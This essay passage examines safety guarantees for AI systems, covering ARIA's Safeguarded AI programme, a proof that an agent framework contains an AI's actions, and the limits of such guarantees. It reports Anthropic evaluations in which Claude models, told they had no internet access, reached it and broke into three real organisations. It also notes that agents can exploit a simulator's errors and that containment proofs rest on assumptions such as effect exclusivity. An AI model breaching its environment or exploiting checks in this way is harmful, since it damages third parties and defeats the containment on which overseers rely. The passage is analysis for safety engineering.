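The broadest reply from proponents of world models is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The engineering cases support this, since people can check conditions against an assurance's limits only if those limits are recorded. But an explicit model contains only what its builders thought of. Moisseiff's explicit calculations for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge left out the forces that destroyed it.

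They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to guarantee safety. But a plan needs an accurate model of only one route to its goal, which is not enough for a guarantee that has to cover every route to harm.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially led. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and that a successful demonstration would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

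AI progress invalidated some of the assumptions behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a competition that would have funded a dedicated machine-learning team because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof, and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had also falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

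Ammann has since become programme director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. Ammann writes in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's newest applications are eight cybersecurity projects, with £22 million of funding, that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The funding call had a separate track for adversarial evaluation. The programme ends in late 2027.

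This change means that the main demonstrations will now be in software, where the critics had the fewest doubts and where there is a good precedent. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. The change does not show that the critics were right, since ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason and still wants its tools to work for power grids and medical devices.

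If AI agents take over finding proofs, people's main job will be to check what the proofs depend on. Ammann's thesis predicts that trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding ways to help people audit them.

### A proof about the boundary

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives an example of a narrow guarantee for an AI agent. An agent acts through a framework, ordinary software that turns a model's requests into actions such as sending data or deleting a file. Moon and Varshney verified a small framework called PocketFlow and proved nothing about the AI itself. They proved that the framework never carries out an action that breaks the policy, whatever actions the AI requests through the interface and in whatever order. A proof checker confirmed each step.

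Inside the boundary, the AI therefore can't find a sequence of requests that gets a forbidden action through, no matter how skilled it is or how hard it searches. This avoids one of the worst problems with learned simulators, which is that agents can exploit their errors.

In return, the guarantee covers much less. It can't stop an agent from lying, because it covers the agent's actions and not the meaning of its words. It also assumes that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified interface, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The proof doesn't cover faults in the operating system or hardware. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, underneath the framework, but sandboxes can fail too, and they mention a flaw in the Linux operating system that went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

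### A test environment with an open connection

Effect exclusivity can also fail because of a much more ordinary problem, such as a misunderstanding between two companies. Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models on simulated networks, most of which have no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the test environment, and neither company knew that the models were connected.

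The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed one of its own, and had identified all three by the next day. The three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything.

The false assumption had thus gone undetected for about three months, although a search exposed its effects in a day or two. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now requires a check of each environment's isolation before every evaluation, and real-time monitoring. It has also asked testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment, which may be false. Anthropic later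 signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The incidents were not a failure of formal verification, because nobody had claimed to have proved mathematically that these tests were isolated. But a proof like Moon and Varshney's would not have covered the incidents if the open connection had bypassed the verified interface, so somebody would still have had to check the network.

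### Which lessons carry over

An AI system can change the conditions that its developers modelled. Dalrymple and his co-authors say that developers should assume this will happen, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. In their more modest example, a self-driving car might complete a million miles safely, but other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they got used to them. LTCM's success similarly attracted imitators, whose trades made LTCM's own trades more dangerous. AI could change conditions much faster than shipping did in Baltimore, where ships took decades to outgrow the Key Bridge, because a company can put a new AI system into use around the world in a day.

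An AI agent also chooses its actions, so the relevant ε is the model's error rate on the actions the agent selects. That rate could be close to 1 even if the model is rarely wrong about randomly chosen actions, because a search for the best-looking action tends to find the model's mistakes, as with the learned simulators. A model that sets sound limits avoids this problem, but only if the limits hold for unusual actions as well as common ones.

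Identical copies of an AI agent can also all fail at once. Suppose 10,000 copies each have a 1-in-a-million chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, one occurs about every 100 days, and the developers can learn from it. If all the copies share an error that the same event would trigger, all 10,000 fail together, on average about once every 2,700 years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a year without incidents counts as 3.65 million days of experience in the first case and only 365 in the second.

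*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests combining several models to detect malicious inputs, and multiplying their failure rates if the failures are independent. Language models make too many of the same mistakes for anyone to assume that independence.

Bridge and reactor engineers have two advantages that AI developers mostly lack. They can rely on well-tested physical laws, which is why their worst errors tended to be in the loads and conditions they chose to design for, not in the mechanics. No comparable laws describe how people will respond to an AI system. Engineers also have long operating records. Airliners have made hundreds of millions of flights, but a company may replace an AI model within months, and the old model's record is only partial evidence about the new one.

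AI developers do have some advantages. They can record everything a system does, run the same test thousands of times and return to an earlier version quickly, as airlines did with the A320's software. They can often pause an AI agent without harm, whereas nobody can pause an aircraft in flight. Guarantees are therefore most promising where an agent acts through a few known channels on a system that people understand, and where the agent can be stopped safely.

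### Risk assessment and safety cases

Other researchers are adapting older engineering methods. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version of probabilistic risk assessment that covers effects on society as well as technical failures.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains why this is difficult. The traditional method assumes that analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. But a language model in an open-ended setting can fail without an obvious sign like a pump that stops moving water, because its wrong answer may look as good as a correct one. Analysts may therefore miss failure scenarios and undercount how often they happen.

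A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment" (quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The argument can include proofs, tests and human oversight. Because it is made for a specific application and environment, it should no longer count as valid when either changes.

Some recent safety cases also list their own weaknesses, which researchers call defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example whose main claim contains a target of 1 in 10,000. One listed defeater is that nobody has derived this number or assessed how much confidence it deserves. Another is that an AI system may use strategies no human would think of, so comparisons with human abilities could understate the risk.

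The unsupported number resembles NASA management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the Shuttle, but here the analysts acknowledge that it lacks support. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the assumptions behind every defeater, including dismissed defeaters, so that reviewers look again when circumstances change. That would help with slow changes, such as ships getting larger in Baltimore, if someone is responsible for noticing them.

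### Questions to ask about a guarantee

Anyone who relies on a model-relative guarantee should ask what it assumes, what evidence supports each assumption, how people will find out if one stops being true, and what will protect them then. Here are possible answers for the water tank and for an agent framework like the one that Moon and Varshney verified:

| Question | Water tank | Verified agent framework |
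|---|---|---|
| What does it assume? | Water rises by at most 10 cm a minute, the valve closes in two minutes, and the gauge is accurate | Every outside effect passes through the interface |
| What is the evidence? | Recent tests of the pumps, valve and gauge | Checks of the network, operating system and hardware |
| How would people notice a departure? | A monitor compares the actual rise with the limit | Network monitoring that does not depend on the framework |
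| What protects people then? | An overflow pipe | A sandbox with no route to critical systems |

Collecting the evidence for a guarantee is often the hardest part. Developers need about 30,000 independent, error-free steps to show with 95% confidence that a world model is wrong in no more than 1 step in 10,000. Those steps must also resemble the ones the agent will take in use, which is hard to arrange before anyone has used it. If developers can't collect such evidence, they should not present the guarantee as a figure for real-world risk.

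The last question matters even when the evidence is good. If there is a 1% chance that one of the assumptions about the tank is false, and the tank would then certainly overflow, the risk of overflow is 1 in 100. An overflow pipe that works 99 times in 100 cuts that risk to 1 in 10,000, as long as the larger pump that made the assumption false doesn't also deliver more water than the pipe can carry.
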